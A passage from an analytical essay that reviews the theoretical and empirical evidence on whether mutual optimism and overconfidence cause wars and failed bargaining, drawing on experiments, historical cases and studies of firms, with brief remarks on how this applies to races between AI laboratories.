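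Fey and Ramsay's other results are harder to answer. In the offer model only A is uncertain, and they think mutual optimism makes sense only if both sides are uncertain. When they give both sides private information, war also occurs in many cases where the two sides are not both optimistic. In one example, each country's strength is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale, the first country's chance of winning ranges from 25% to 75%, and war costs each side a tenth of the prize. The two sides expect too much from war for any deal to satisfy both in only 2% of pairings, yet the solution that Fey and Ramsay calculate implies war in about 75% of them.

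Some countries fight even though neither side is optimistic, because a slightly stronger country makes a higher demand to show its strength and a slightly weaker one copies it. War can occur even when both sides know that the first country has almost no chance of winning, because its demands are sometimes too high for the second to accept. The 75% figure depends heavily on the rule that the first country makes one final offer. But it suggests that looking for wars in which both sides expected to win would miss many of the wars that private information can cause.

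Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, return to the case where either side can start a war and peace requires both to hold back. They prove that if either country might prefer war to the settlement on the basis of its own information, there must be some risk of war. They also prove that if war ever occurs, it sometimes occurs when the two sides are not both optimistic. (Both results are for equilibria in which neither country chooses at random.)

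One of their examples shows how two pessimists can end up fighting. Each country is equally likely to be one of three types. The first two types have a 65% chance of beating the third, and all other contests are even. A settlement gives each side 0.5. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A country of one of the better types puts its chance of winning at 55%, so it expects 0.45 from war and should prefer the settlement. But if it expects a rival of either better type to attack, its own choice matters only against the third type, where war is worth 0.55, so it attacks too. If both countries reason this way, war occurs in eight cases out of nine, although no type is optimistic. There is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which nobody expects an attack.

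This last setting is the closest to racing, because a lab or a government can start a race by itself but can't impose a settlement on a rival that wants to race. The 2007 theorem therefore gives little reason to expect rational rivals to call off a race. The later results do undermine the idea that a race between rational rivals is a sign that both expect to win.

Both sides of the dispute accept that private information can lead to war, but they disagree about whether mutual optimism describes this process well. Much of their disagreement depends on how mutual optimism is defined. For overconfidence, a more important question is what happens to the theorem when beliefs are biased.

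### Which biases survive a rival's willingness to fight

According to the summary of Fey and Ramsay's 2007 paper, their result "extends to situations in which there is bounded rationality and/or non-common priors", but the paper itself supports a narrower claim.

Fey and Ramsay prove that war remains impossible in their setting even for some leaders who handle information badly, such as by ignoring unpleasant reports or failing to notice what a missing report implies. They impose two conditions. A leader must never rule out the true situation, and his errors must be nested, meaning that whenever the possibilities he considers in two situations overlap, one set contains the other. The theorem still holds because such a leader has to be willing to fight in every situation in which war occurs, including the one where he has thrown away the most information, which leaves his estimate too vague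 but not inflated.

The theorem fails if either condition does. In one of Fey and Ramsay's counterexamples, a leader rules out defeat and therefore fights. The other is less extreme. The first country would lose in two situations, each with a probability of 1/4, and win in a third, with a probability of 3/8. In the remaining situation, the countries don't fight. The second country can't tell the first three situations apart, so it correctly gives itself a 57% chance of winning. The first country recognises the winning situation when it is in it, but in each losing situation it thinks it may be in the winning one and gives itself a 60% chance. It therefore counts the winning situation twice. If the settlement is an even split and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, both countries prefer to fight in all three situations.

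The common prior is a stronger assumption. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that it "plays a critical role" in their analysis, and that rivals whose beliefs differ for reasons other than information may go to war even in their setting. They credit Alastair Smith and Allan Stam with a 2004 model in which this happens. They also prove that any game in which rational players have different priors is equivalent to one in which players share a prior but process information badly, and vice versa. Their theorem therefore covers only the differences in priors that correspond to the errors it allows. The extension to imperfect reasoning in their 2019 paper also keeps the common prior.

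The proof fails if two leaders have no common prior, even when they have no secrets from each other. Suppose each has seen all the evidence about both armies and still believes that his own has an 85% chance of winning. They have square-root utility, the settlement is an even split, and war lowers each leader's utility by 0.1. Each expects a utility of 0.75 from fighting and 0.71 from settling, so both stand firm, although either could have half the prize by asking for it. With a common prior, their estimates would add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.7. Neither learns anything from the other's willingness to fight, because he already knew about it and thinks it is a mistake.

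Countries can also be biased without overrating themselves. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) examines countries that know how often rivals are strong and how often they would win, but ignore the connection between the two. In its simplest example, each country is equally likely to be rich or poor, and the winner of a war takes everything both own, minus the cost of the war. Suppose a rich country owns 100, a poor one owns nothing, and the war costs 5. Suppose also that a rich country beats a poor one 90% of the time and another rich one half the time.

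A rich country that reasons correctly expects 91.5 from war, so it prefers to keep its 100. A naive one multiplies its average chance of winning (70%) by the average spoils (145) and expects 101.5. It overlooks that the rivals with the most to take are also the hardest to beat. Two naive rich countries would together expect 203 from a war that leaves the winner only 195. They are making much the same mistake as a dice player who bets on a 4 because she hasn't considered what Bob's agreement implies.

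An explanation based on private information requires facts that only one side knows and a reason the rivals don't share them, which the temptation to bluff provides. An explanation based on bias instead requires either a disagreement that would remain even if the rivals had all the same evidence, or a failure to learn from what the other side does. Slantchev and Tarar describe a leader who fits this second explanation. He thinks he is stronger and believes his opponent is incapable of seeing it, so her readiness to fight doesn't trouble him. A leader who merely ignores bad news might not fit, since in Fey and Ramsay's setting that error alone doesn't lead to war.

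A risk-averse rival that sees how overconfident its opponent is can often concede enough to prevent a war and still be better off than if it fought. An explanation based on bias therefore has to cover both one leader's excessive optimism and what his opponent believed and was prepared to offer.

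## Evidence that overconfidence leads to fighting

To show that overconfidence leads to fighting, researchers need to know what the rivals believed beforehand and how good their chances really were. Knowing what leaders believed in disputes that ended peacefully also helps. Historical records seldom contain all of this information. Experiments can provide it, although the players have far less at stake than governments do.

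### Wargame players who expected to win

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006), in *Overconfidence in Wargames*, asked 200 people to lead imaginary countries in a computer game. Each player faced one opponent in a dispute over diamonds on their shared border, and could negotiate, arm or attack. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among all 200 players, with 1 as the best. The 186 players with complete data predicted an average rank of 72, whereas accurate predictions would have averaged about 100.

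The average player expected to do better than about 64% of the others. This figure may overstate their overconfidence, because some players may have named the rank they thought most likely instead of averaging all the ranks they thought possible. Expected and actual rank were also negatively correlated, which is harder to explain away. Players who predicted a high finish tended to do worse than those who predicted a modest one. The players' confidence can't have come from good evidence of their skill, and it may have hurt them by drawing them into damaging fights.

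The study is best known for finding that confident players were more likely to attack without provocation. Attackers had predicted better ranks than the other players, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If the two groups were equally confident, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about one experiment in twenty. By a bound that the statisticians Sellke, Bayarri and Berger published in 2001, such a p-value favours a real difference over no difference by at most about 2.5 to 1. The team also looked at the effects of sex and testosterone, and making more comparisons raises the odds that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance.

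The link between confidence and attacking also loses statistical significance when men and women are analysed separately. Men were more confident than women and attacked more often, so some other difference between the sexes may explain both. But the smaller samples could also explain the loss of significance, since an equally strong effect in a sample half the size would have a p-value of about 0.16.

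Even if the link is real, two risk-averse rivals who each held the average player's belief could still settle. If each gives itself a 64% chance of winning and has square-root utility, each would accept 41% of the prize, which leaves 18% over. Two risk-neutral rivals with the same beliefs could settle only if fighting cost each of them at least 14% of the prize. If a player with square-root utility inferred his chance of beating his opponent from his expected rank, he would refuse an even split only if he expected to finish 59th or better.

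### How far officials' judgments are off

Officials who assess threats for a living might judge better than volunteers in a game. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four defence colleges, including the US National War College, and more than 90% of most cohorts took part. Friedman asked them to estimate the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

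When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. The table shows this result and some others, along with how an actor with square-root utility would be affected if it misjudged its own chance of winning by the same amounts.

| Chance that officials gave | How often the statements were true | Share of the prize an actor would demand at the stated chance | Share it would demand at the true rate |
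|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 1% | 10% |
| 80% | 55% | 64% | 30% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 32% |
| 95% | 62% | 90% | 38% |

Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score (the average squared error of their estimates) was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have given them a better score, 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better on a different set of questions. When they gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time.

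Errors as large as the officials' could block a deal. Suppose A believes it has a 90% chance of winning when its true chance is 57%, and B correctly puts its chance at 43%. With square-root utility, A demands 81% of the prize and B needs just over 18%, so a settlement is barely possible. If B is also slightly overconfident, no settlement is possible.

However, Friedman measured how certain officials were of whatever they believed, and didn't ask about their own chances in a contest. That is closer to overprecision than to an inflated view of one's own side. The difference matters because overprecision can also make peace easier. A leader who gives his side a 10% chance when the true chance is 32%, as in the first row of the table, is too sure of himself, but he will settle for too little.

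Friedman did find one bias that runs in a single direction, which is that officials tended to overrate the chance that whatever statement they were considering was true. For example, he asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Since both can't be true, the average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the pairs.

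Friedman suggests that the same tendency may contribute to mutual optimism in war. On its own it would prevent few settlements. If two rivals each believed they had a 55% chance of winning, they could settle if they were risk-neutral and fighting cost each of them at least a twentieth of the prize. If they had square-root utility, about 40% of the prize would be left after each got enough to settle. The direction of the bias also depends on the question, because officials would tend to answer too high whether they were asked how likely their own side is to win or how likely the enemy is to win. The bias favours war only where planners usually ask whether an operation will succeed and seldom ask whether it will fail.

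The officials also answered the survey quickly, and would presumably take more care over a real decision. Friedman argues that quick intuitions still matter, because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often decide with little analysis. His example is the Bush administration, which invaded Iraq on the untested assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

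Studies of written intelligence assessments have had mixed results. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, and Nicholas Miller, who found that American estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved. If careful analysis can remove the error or even reverse it, then the survey exaggerates how overconfident governments are when they use their analysts. It may be a better guide to leaders who don't. (Two minutes of reading about earlier cohorts' overconfidence also improved officials' scores.)

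### Confidence in a shrinking-prize negotiation

Confident people may differ from others in many ways, so a link between confidence and conflict doesn't prove that one causes the other. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem in *Absolute Versus Relative Success* by changing people's confidence at random.

In one experiment, 298 people in France, mostly students, took a short quiz and were paired with someone who had a similar score. Both partners then answered 30 more questions, and their correct answers earned money for a joint prize. Each participant then saw a coloured ball that indicated, correctly three times out of four, whether they had outscored their partner. Participants couldn't tell their partners which colour they had seen.

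The partners then had to divide the prize into shares of 70% and 30%. If both claimed the larger share, they had three minutes to argue by text message. After that, the prize shrank steadily until one of them gave in or, after 30 seconds, nothing was left. Only 6% of pairs agreed at once, 36% agreed during the three minutes, 43% agreed while the prize was shrinking, and 15% got nothing.

| What the partners learned | Number of pairs | Average share of the original prize | Lost through delay or deadlock |
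|---|---|---|---|
| Both got good news | 23 | 27% each | 46% |
| One good, one bad | 102 | 44% for the one with good news, 36% for the other | 20% |
| Both got bad news | 24 | 39% each | 22% |

Pairs in which both partners got good news lost more than twice as much as the others. Soldà and colleagues estimate that each 10-percentage-point increase in the partners' combined confidence made the pair lose about 4% of the original prize. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to almost 8%. But the ball's colour was random once the researchers controlled for who had actually done better, so this is the best evidence that confidence causes bargaining to fail.

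It also shows why a negotiator might want to be confident. Good news raised a participant's average take from 39% to 44% of the prize when their partner had bad news, but reduced it from 36% to 27% when their partner had good news. In both situations, the more confident partner got the larger part of whatever was left. Someone who cares only about getting more than their partner therefore has no reason to become less confident, even if both end up with less.

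The confident participants may have been reasoning correctly. Someone who thought she had a 50% chance of having outscored her partner and then got good news should have raised her estimate to 75%. If both partners did so, their estimates would add up to 150%, just like those of two labs that have each made a secret breakthrough. Soldà and colleagues therefore call these participants "highly confident" rather than "overconfident".

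The rules also made conflict more likely by banning the even split that most people would have chosen. The better quiz player had no advantage in the standoff, and if neither player gave in, both got nothing, so holding out was not a gamble on winning a contest. Confidence must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people feel that they deserved more. Confident participants did write more messages claiming that they deserved the larger share or would not back down. A government that is sure it deserves to lead may also bargain hard, but that belief is different from expecting to win a fight.

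### Secret alliances as a test of mutual optimism

*Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, 2016) uses secret alliances to study disagreement between real states. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent thinks, so both sides may expect to win a war. Historians can now check which alliances were secret at the time.

According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub calculated the chance of winning that each state in a pair would have given itself. They counted the strength of the state and its allies, the strength of the opponent and its public allies, and a guess at any secret allies the opponent had. They then compared these estimates with the start of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They accounted for the two states' relative power, the distance between them, their forms of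 government and their existing alliances.

Mutual optimism raised the chance of a dispute by about three-fifths, from 2.7% to 4.3%. With optimism measured on a sliding scale, the chance rose by about a fifth, from 2.6% to 3.1%, when the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning added up to 1.3 instead of 0.8. Disputes remained rare in both cases.

The bargaining theory suggests the effect should be modest, since two risk-averse rivals can usually still settle when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.3. The finding may also have another cause, because states that expect trouble have more reason to sign secret alliances. Some secret alliances must still be missing from the data, though, which could make the measured effect too small.

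Bas and Schub's results support the explanation based on private information. They provide little evidence about overconfidence, since each state's estimate followed from facts that it had and its opponent lacked. The results could have been the same if every leader had been unbiased. Bas and Schub's example, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, fits this explanation. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and Serbia counted on Russian support without knowing how far Germany had committed itself to Austria-Hungary. Once Germany made its position clear, Russia backed down, Serbia followed, and there was no war.

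### What leaders believed before real wars

The main evidence that bias causes wars comes from case histories, and the outbreak of the First World War is the standard example. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) points out that when Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, a step certain to start a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. If each side had taken the other's enthusiasm as evidence of strength, as Fey and Ramsay's dice players do, at least one should have become less keen to fight.

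In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argued that leaders are prone to positive illusions, which make them too ready to fight. He compared crises that led to war, in 1914 and in Vietnam, with the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which did not lead to war at the time. He also examined the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In his account, leaders were more confident before the wars than in the crises that ended peacefully.

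*Why Hawks Win* (2006), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, lists the biases that psychologists had found over forty years of research and concludes that all of them favour hawks, the advisers who prefer force to concessions. Excessive optimism about winning is only one of these biases. People also attribute a rival's hostility to its character when the rival may be responding to their own actions, and they think less of a proposal once they learn that their rival made it. When every option involves a loss, people often gamble on avoiding the loss altogether.

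The last two biases can lead to fighting without any overconfidence. An actor with square-root utility who is offered half the prize would normally fight only if it thought its chance of winning was above 71%. If it distrusts the offer so much that half seems no better than 40%, it will fight if it thinks its chance is above 63%. A leader who believes the whole prize already belongs to him is even more willing to fight, because he sees an even split as losing half. If he feels losses in proportion to their square root, losing everything is only 1.41 times as bad as losing half, so he will fight whenever he thinks his chance of winning is above 29%.

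The claim that every bias favours hawks is probably too strong. A dislike of losses can also stop a leader from risking territory he already holds. Moore and Healy's quizzes showed that people tend to underrate themselves relative to others on tasks they find very hard, which ought to make rivals more willing to settle. A list of biases also doesn't show how strongly each one affects a cabinet deciding whether to go to war.

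Selection is a more basic problem with the historical evidence. If leaders were confident before 70% of wars, we can't tell whether confidence contributed to war without knowing how often they were confident in crises that ended peacefully. If that rate is also 70%, confidence made no difference. Johnson's inclusion of Munich and Cuba improved on lists of military disasters, but comparing so few cases can't separate the effect of confidence from that of everything else that differed between them. The leaders in the Cuban crisis, for instance, faced a nuclear war that would have made victory almost worthless.

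Historians also know how each war ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that learning the outcome of an event makes people think it was more predictable. Someone who knows that a campaign failed will therefore find it hard to judge how good its prospects looked at the start. For example, Vladimir Putin expected to prevail when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and many observers later questioned his rationality. But most Western analysts had also expected Russia to win, because it had far greater resources. When outside experts make the same mistake as a leader, the mistake is poor evidence that he overrated his own side.

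Counting wars avoids some of the difficulties of individual cases. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites studies which found that states lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and more than half of those they started since 1945. The record since 1500 doesn't suggest wild overconfidence. A state that wins 60% of its wars may have been right to fight them if its opponents offered little in a settlement. With square-root utility, a 60% chance of winning is better than any settlement worth less than 36% of the prize, but much worse than a settlement worth half of it.

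Decisions to fight since 1945 are harder to defend. A state with a chance of winning below 50% should prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter. So either these states had very bad offers, or their leaders misjudged their chances or expected to benefit personally from fighting. Telling these explanations apart requires information about the offers as well as the win rate.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the best-known case of a country starting a war with doubtful prospects. The United States had frozen Japan's assets that July, which cut off most of Japan's oil, and the Japanese navy had reserves for only about two years. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told the prime minister in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in a longer war. A government research institute predicted in the summer of 1941 that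 Japan would lose.

Japan's leaders chose war because the alternatives seemed so bad. The United States was demanding that Japan withdraw from China, and if Japan waited, it would run out of oil and become too weak to fight. A risk-averse actor with square-root utility will fight if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20% and expects to keep only 4% of the prize by giving in. Such an actor can choose war without being overconfident.

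Japan's leaders knew they couldn't conquer the United States, but they were optimistic that early victories would persuade it to accept a negotiated peace. They misjudged how Americans would react to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that states start wars only when they expect to win outright, but a weaker one to the claim that wars involve overconfidence of some kind. The case also shows that researchers have to ask what a leader was confident about.

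### When overconfidence pays

Two models published in 2011 show how overconfident rivals could take over even if their overconfidence leads to many losing fights.

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler imagine pairs of individuals who can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the prize. Each has only a rough idea of the other's strength and claims the prize if it believes it is the stronger. Overconfident individuals, who overestimate their own strength, prosper as long as the prize is large enough relative to the harm from fighting.

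A numerical example shows why. Suppose the prize is worth four times the harm from a fight. Against a rival who is certain to fight, claiming the prize brings a net gain on average if the chance of winning is above 25%. An unbiased individual claims only when it thinks it is the stronger, so it passes up every contest in which its chance is between 25% and 50%. It also passes up prizes that a timid rival would have let it take without a fight. An overconfident individual claims more of both kinds of prize.

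In this model, overconfidence makes up for a bad decision rule. An individual with accurate beliefs who compared the prize with the cost would also claim at a 30% chance of winning, without needing to believe the chance was above 50%. The model therefore explains how overconfidence could have evolved in creatures that follow simple rules, but it doesn't show that a government would benefit from deceiving itself.

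*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson and colleagues) simulates 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state multiplies its own strength by a fixed "confidence factor" when deciding whether to attack, so a state with a factor of 2 acts as if it were twice as strong as it is. It uses the correct strength for its neighbours and attacks the one it has the best chance of beating, if it estimates that chance at above 50%. Real strength then determines the odds, and the winner takes a province. The states can't negotiate.

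The states began with a typical confidence factor of 1, which means no bias. By the end, when wars had usually left only one state, the typical factor averaged about 1.6, and it was above 1 for every grid size and every other setting that Johnson and colleagues tried. Only moderate overconfidence was an advantage, since states with extremely high factors did badly.

In the model, overconfident states fought more wars, and although many were destroyed, a few won several in a row early on and became too strong to stop. Johnson and colleagues compare this to buying more lottery tickets. Overconfident states also tended to attack weak neighbours at the same time as others did, so the victim had to divide its forces. Weak states could not combine in the same way because the model has no defensive alliances.

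As in Johnson and Fowler's model, the advantage of overconfidence depends on the decision rule. When Johnson and colleagues made states wait for a chance of winning well above 50% before attacking, overconfidence helped even more, because states that judged their chances accurately missed many wars they would probably have won. With a threshold below 50%, underconfident states did best. Overconfidence also became less useful as the losses from fighting rose. Johnson and colleagues do not claim that it still benefits states today, and suggest that the losses from modern wars have probably become too great for that.

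Both models measure success by what spreads through a population, which is very different from what a single risk-averse actor would want. Suppose a state can fight four wars in a row, each with a 60% chance of doubling what it owns and a 40% chance of losing everything. It has about a 13% chance of surviving all four, and would then own 16 times what it started with. A hundred bold states that fought these wars would on average end up with about twice their original combined wealth, more than a hundred cautious states that stayed out, but about 87 of the bold states would be gone. A state with square-root utility would value fighting all four wars the same as keeping about 27% of what it owns and losing the rest.

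The same problem appears in a single contest if a loss can't be recovered. Suppose the prize is worth four times the cost of fighting, and the rival is certain to fight. With square-root utility, a rich state whose wealth is a hundred times the cost should still fight if its chance of winning is above about 25%, almost the same threshold as without risk aversion. A state whose entire wealth equals the cost would be left with nothing if it lost, so its threshold is 50%. Such a state should fight only when it is probably the stronger, and overconfidence would lead it into fights it should avoid. With logarithmic utility, it should never fight, since no prize would make up for the risk of ending up with nothing.

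A race for a decisive advantage, in which the loser gets nothing, is closer to the poor state's position than to the rich one's. Boldness may still help if it makes the rival give up, since the bold side then wins without a fight. If neither gives up, the loser has no later chance to recover its losses. And if the contest could destroy both sides, as a nuclear war might, the bold side may not survive to benefit.

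## Optimism among firms competing over technology

Firms enter markets and start research projects far more often than states go to war, so economists have more cases to study than historians of war do. Economists can also recreate these decisions in a laboratory. Their work suggests that overconfidence affects whether competitors enter a contest, whether they accept a settlement, and how much they spend on winning. Confidence that leads a firm to enter a contest can also make it try less hard after entering.

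### Betting on skill and betting on luck

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, turned the decision to enter a market into a game. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, describe the game in detail and repeat it. In each round, 12 to 16 players start with $10 each and learn how many places the market has (2, 4, 6 or 8). They then decide simultaneously whether to enter. Those who stay out keep their $10. Each entrant gets a rank, and those who rank high enough for a place share $50, with higher ranks getting more. The other entrants lose their $10.

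The ranking is random in half of the 24 rounds and in the other half depends on how well the players do on puzzles or on a quiz about sports and current events. They take these tests only after making all their decisions. Nobody learns their rank until the end, so players can't learn from their losses. Every player makes decisions under both kinds of ranking, so a taste for gambling can't explain a difference between the two.

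With four places, the successful entrants gain $20, $15, $10 and $5, an average of $12.50. A risk-neutral player should enter if he thinks his chance of getting a place is above 44%. A player with square-root utility who treated the $10 as all he owned would need a chance of about 67%, close to the 71% needed to refuse an even split of a prize.

In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, the entrants' combined profit was $50 minus $10 for each entrant who didn't get a place, so as a group they broke even when five entrants missed out. The table shows their average combined profit per round.

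| Sessions | Random ranking | Ranking by skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $16.87 | −$1.56 | $18.43 |
| Ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 | $8.96 |
| Invitation said that skill would matter | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $27.09 |

The players were fairly cautious about entering when luck decided the ranking, but much less so when their own skill decided it. About three players too many entered under luck and the group still made money, whereas about five too many entered under skill and the profit disappeared.

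Camerer and Lovallo also asked the players to forecast the number of entrants, and paid them for correct forecasts, to check whether they had entered because they expected fewer rivals. A player who expects ten entrants for four places is predicting that they will lose $10 in total, or an average of $1 each. If he enters anyway, he presumably expects to do better than the average entrant. Danková and Servátka report that Camerer and Lovallo concluded from the forecasts that the main cause of excess entry was overconfidence about skill, rather than underestimating the number of entrants.

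The losses were largest when people knew from the invitation that their earnings would depend on their knowledge of sports and current events. People who thought they knew a lot about them signed up, but they seem to have forgotten that the other players had signed up for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect. Suppose a student knows more about sport than 80% of all students. If only the more knowledgeable half sign up, he knows more than just 60% of the people he will face. With a 60% chance of winning a two-person contest and square-root utility, he should accept a guaranteed 36% of the prize instead of competing. If he forgets who signed up, he will think his chance is 80% and hold out for 64% of the prize.

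The evidence for this effect is weaker than it first appears. Six of the original eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka ran their first experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. The entrants' combined profit averaged $29 when luck decided the ranking and $26 when skill did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Leaving out two sessions that weren't directly comparable gave somewhat stronger evidence of an effect (p = 0.08). Telling people in advance that skill would matter reduced entry, mainly because the women who then signed up entered less often. These women also did worse on the quiz, so their caution was justified. In a second experiment, which ranked players by how well they added numbers, skill made no difference to entry.

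Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding doesn't hold in a population of both sexes. But in their first experiment, the difference between skill and luck was not significantly larger for men than for women, so the presence of women may not be the whole explanation.

Grieco and Hogarth question whether excess entry requires overconfidence. They argue that people like to bet on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent, even if they don't overrate their chances. Their experiment supported this, although it also found reference group neglect.

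AI laboratories may face the same kind of selection. The people who found or join a leading laboratory are presumably among the best in their field, but so are the people at its rivals. If every laboratory hires from the top tenth of engineers, someone who is better than 95% of all engineers is only average among those hired. An executive who compares his team with the engineers he has known over his career could easily overrate it.

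However, laboratories have information that the players lacked. They know who their main rivals are, hire people from them and can try their products. Reference group neglect therefore seems more likely among new companies and their investors than among laboratories that have competed for years. The players did know how many places the market had, whereas nobody knows how many companies AI will support. If there is room for eight, much of the apparent excess entry could prove profitable.

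### Chief executives who keep their options

Several studies infer how confident executives at established companies are from the executives' own investments. Companies pay chief executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day they receive the options. An executive can typically use the options after four years, and they expire after ten. She can't sell them or legally bet against her company's shares, and much of her wealth already depends on the company. If she is risk-averse, she should cash in her options well before they expire, provided the share price has risen enough.

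Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, treated a chief executive as overconfident if she still held stock options five years before they expired even though the share price had risen by at least 67%. They took this measure from the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate. It classified about half of the executives as overconfident but could not classify many others, for instance because their companies' shares had never risen that far.

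A study of 290 large American companies between 1980 and 1994 found that when an overconfident chief executive took over, the company's number of patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, was 25% to 35% higher. Companies with overconfident chief executives also spent about 17% more on research and development and got more patents from each dollar of past research spending.

The link was stronger in industries with more competition. Galasso and Simcoe explain this with a model in which a chief executive innovates to prove her talent. Her pay rises if she succeeds, but she has to leave for another industry if she fails. An overconfident executive underestimates the chance of failure. Success is better proof of talent in a competitive industry, where weak managers rarely succeed, so she has more to gain from it there.

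Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found a similar link in data from 1993 to 2003, but only in innovative industries. In an earlier version of the paper, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010) found that companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share returns but no lower sales or return on assets.

Overconfident executives may suit shareholders because their overconfidence offsets their excessive caution. A shareholder who owns many companies would prefer a 60% chance of winning a whole market to a guaranteed half of it. A chief executive with square-root utility would take the half unless she believed her chance was above 71%. If she overestimates it at 75%, she will take the gamble, as the shareholder prefers. This argument depends on shareholders being able to spread their risks, which they couldn't do if a race for powerful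 AI ended in a disaster that harmed everybody.

The main objection is that an executive may keep her stock options because she knows something good about the company. If she has seen promising research that investors haven't, the patents would follow without any overconfidence. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, mention this possibility along with several others. The executive may want to postpone a tax bill, may have hedged her risk another way, or may have a board that won't let her exercise the options.

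Galasso and Simcoe reply that, in Malmendier and Tate's data, executives who held on to their options earned no more on average than if they had cashed them in and invested in an index of large American companies. If most of them had been acting on good inside information, they should have earned more. But because this is an average, a minority may still have been well informed, and that minority may have run the most innovative companies.

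Kaplan and colleagues studied late exercisers using a consulting firm's assessments of candidates for senior jobs, which were based on four-hour interviews. Of the candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those kept valuable options into the final year before they expired. These nine had scored lower than the others on analytical skills, listening and openness to criticism, which fits what psychologists have found about overconfident people. But nine is a small number, and the interviewers didn't rate overconfidence directly. The nine also scored lower on creativity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such executives are better innovators.

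The measure also depends on how risk-averse executives are. The 67% cut-off assumes that an executive has two-thirds of her wealth in the company and a relative risk aversion of 3. An executive with square-root utility, whose relative risk aversion is only 0.5, would be willing to wait for a larger rise, so the measure could classify her as overconfident when she was only less risk-averse than it assumes. Malmendier and Tate considered risk tolerance as an explanation but still favoured overconfidence, partly because the same executives tended to make acquisitions that reduced their companies' value.

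Innovative companies might also choose confident leaders, in which case the leaders' confidence would not have caused the innovation. Galasso and Simcoe found no unusual trend in innovation before an overconfident executive arrived. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that the link between overconfidence and innovation remained when they excluded executives who were new to their firms. Both results make this explanation less likely, but neither study could assign leaders to companies at random.

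### Entering, refusing to share and trying harder

More patents are evidence of more investment or better results, but they don't show whether an overconfident executive would refuse to share a market with a rival. Economists can separate these effects with a Tullock contest, a model in which a player's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. They have used the model to study patent races, lobbying and wars.

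Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, assume that an overconfident player overrates the effect of his own effort by a factor λ. He judges his rivals' efforts correctly and thinks that any rival who disagrees with him is mistaken. In the simplest version, the prize is worth 1, each unit of effort costs 1, and n risk-neutral players are equally able and equally overconfident. Each then believes that his chance of winning is λ/(λ + n − 1), and each spends

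λ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)².

Two players with accurate beliefs (λ = 1) each spend 0.25. If each believes his effort counts four times as much as it does, each thinks he has an 80% chance of winning but spends only 0.16, because a player who already expects to win has less to gain from trying harder. Makridakis and Moleskis make a similar point about employees who think they are better than their colleagues and so put in less effort.

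The same two players would refuse to share the prize equally, because each expects to get 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 from the contest, which is more than half. The contest is really worth only 0.34 to each of them. Their overconfidence prevents a settlement and also makes the contest less intense.

With two players, each expects the contest to be worth the square of his believed chance of winning, as a share of the prize. He therefore refuses an even split only if he puts that chance above 71% again, even though he is risk-neutral. The cost of effort deters him exactly as much as square-root utility deters an actor in a contest that costs nothing.

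Overconfidence can have the opposite effect on effort when there are more players. The table shows total spending as a share of the prize, with each player's estimate of their own chance of winning in brackets.

| Players | Accurate beliefs | Each overrates his effort twofold | Each overrates his effort fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.44 (67%) | 0.32 (80%) |
| 3 | 0.67 (33%) | 0.75 (50%) | 0.67 (67%) |
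| 5 | 0.80 (20%) | 1.11 (33%) | 1.25 (50%) |

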